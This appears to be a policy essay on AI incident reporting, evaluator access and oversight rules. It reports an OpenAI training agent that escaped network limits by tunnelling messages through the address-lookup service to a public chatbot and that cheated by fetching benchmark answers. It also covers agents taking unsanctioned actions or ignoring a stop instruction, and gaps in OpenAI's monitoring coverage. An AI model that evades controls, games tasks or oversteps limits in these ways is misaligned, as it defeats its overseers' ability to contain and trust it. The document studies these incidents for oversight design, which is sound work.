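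The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how the companies use the agreement unclear (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The agreement's categories also don't fit control incidents well. It lists "model autonomy" as a dangerous capability but has no category for a badly configured test or a manager's decision to ignore an alert. Smaller developers, evaluation companies such as Trajectory Labs and the public are not part of the agreement.

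Companies also worry that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have, could take secrets to a rival. In OpenAI's pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their company-issued computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, but they expect future reviews to be more open.

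A better compromise, used in software security, is to delay publication until a repair exists. While testing its defences that autumn, OpenAI found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. After OpenAI told them, they issued updates and a public record of the flaw. An AI incident report could follow the same order. The regulator would get the full report immediately, companies with the same weakness would get what they needed to repair it, and the public would get the causes, dates and remedy once publication no longer helped an attacker. The public version should mark every removal so that readers know something is missing.

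McGregor suggests, for a political reason, that governments begin with security incidents. Governments already collect data on software flaws, and companies are used to it, whereas a public list of harms would help people sue powerful firms. A system limited to security incidents would be quicker to set up, but it would leave out cases such as the false police tip, in which an agent caused trouble without breaking into anything.

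### What changed after the summer of 2026

Companies changed some of their practices before any legislature required it. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July and searched for past incidents. OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August and expanded its monitoring. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The pilot with METR and Redwood, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, had already shown what such access could look like.

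The pilot also produced a rare outside estimate of how much internal agent traffic OpenAI could monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that, for GPT-5.5 and models that matched or exceeded it, OpenAI's monitoring system could check only about 75 to 94 per cent of this traffic. It could therefore have missed about 6 to 25 per cent, even if it worked perfectly on the rest. The estimate describes the system as of 21 July, and nobody outside OpenAI has published one for the expanded version.

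Governments mostly made requests and proposals. The White House accord cannot be enforced. The Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers, and would override state law in three areas, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If incident reporting is one of those areas, the Act could replace California's rules just as the state is trying to strengthen them.

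A sceptical essay, *Profitable Panic*, argues that the incidents looked small individually and that the press ignored how often AI systems worked normally. It adds that OpenAI's products kept running throughout its training pause. The complaint about missing base rates is fair, but the rest is less persuasive because some of the incidents stayed small by luck, as when the Philadelphia police's own spam filter caught the false tip. The essay does show how limited a voluntary pause is likely to be, quoting OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves far off the frontier".

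### The escape of 20 September

An agent in training got around OpenAI's new controls within weeks. Its task was to identify the person behind a blog post from a set of clues, and it was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that when the agent's searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the offline copy and looked for the answer there. It then tried to contact a public chatbot. The network blocked the direct request, but the agent found that it could send messages out through the address-lookup service. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get wider access to the web.

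Detection had improved. In July, OpenAI took about 11 days to notice that agents were loose on the internet. This time, Mediafax reports, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The response went much less well than the detection. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. They took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

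OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services by the same kind of route. The monitoring system had underrated the severity of some of them. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, reviewers had sometimes assumed that its attempt to get out had failed. So the 15-minute alert was one success and does not show how reliable the system was overall.

The training run had a safety case, similar to the national security cases that Ortega proposed for models about to be released publicly. OpenAI says its argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The agent disproved the first assumption, and the cases OpenAI found afterwards weakened the second. The September incident shows that safety cases are also useful during training, because when an assumption fails, the developer knows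 which argument no longer holds and what it must repair before restarting. The weakness is that OpenAI both wrote and judged the argument. An outside reviewer might have asked in August whether anything besides the package server could carry messages out.

OpenAI's August technical report contained a lesson about independent security controls, but the company applied it to the address-lookup service only after the escape, when it added two separate blocks, either of which should be enough. OpenAI says its training reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. The company decided not to resume training that model.

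OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the second interruption in two months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades the company had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate that the company had meant to block, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

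This was a much better response than restarting in July with one repaired server, because OpenAI looked for routes that no agent had yet used. However, it concluded only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. OpenAI is also the only source of evidence for the repairs. The lack of news since October is weak evidence that they have held, because the company took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach.

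### From one finding to a rule

A finding by the UK AI Security Institute shows how an incident might lead to an oversight rule. The institute gave agents open internet access during a test with a simulated target network, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the network. The agents had no explicit instructions about what internet use was allowed. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a potential contributing cause, so a regulator should begin by testing whether it contributed.

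Evaluators could use the original instructions in half of the runs and, in the other half, list the outside systems the agent may use and for what purpose. If agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of runs with the original instructions, about the rate the institute recorded for Claude Mythos 5, and clearer instructions halved that rate, each group would need about 550 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The runs should use a simulated internet so that they cannot harm outsiders. Since Trajectory's agents recognised a copied website, evaluators should also record which agents notice the simulation and whether those agents behave differently.

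Clearer instructions may well have only a small effect. Many agents at Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on, and Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after its instructions had told it to stop. If clearer instructions make no measurable difference, the regulator should drop the idea and concentrate on network controls.

If written limits in an agent's instructions do help, a short rule could require them. Anyone who gives an agent internet access in a test would have to list the outside systems it may use, put that list in the agent's instructions, keep a copy with the logs, and report any run in which the agent used a system not on the list. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend instructions that clearly state an agent's task and limits, so the rule would make a voluntary practice compulsory. It should also state that instructions do not replace network controls,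 or a company might rely on instructions alone because they are cheaper.

Suppose the rule takes effect on 1 March 2027. The institute would repeat the experiment with the newest models by 1 September, and the rule would expire on 1 March 2028 unless the regulator published the results and renewed it. If new models stayed within reasonable limits without the list, the rule would no longer be needed and could lapse. If they didn't follow the list, keeping the rule would give false reassurance, and the regulator should instead restrict what agents can access.
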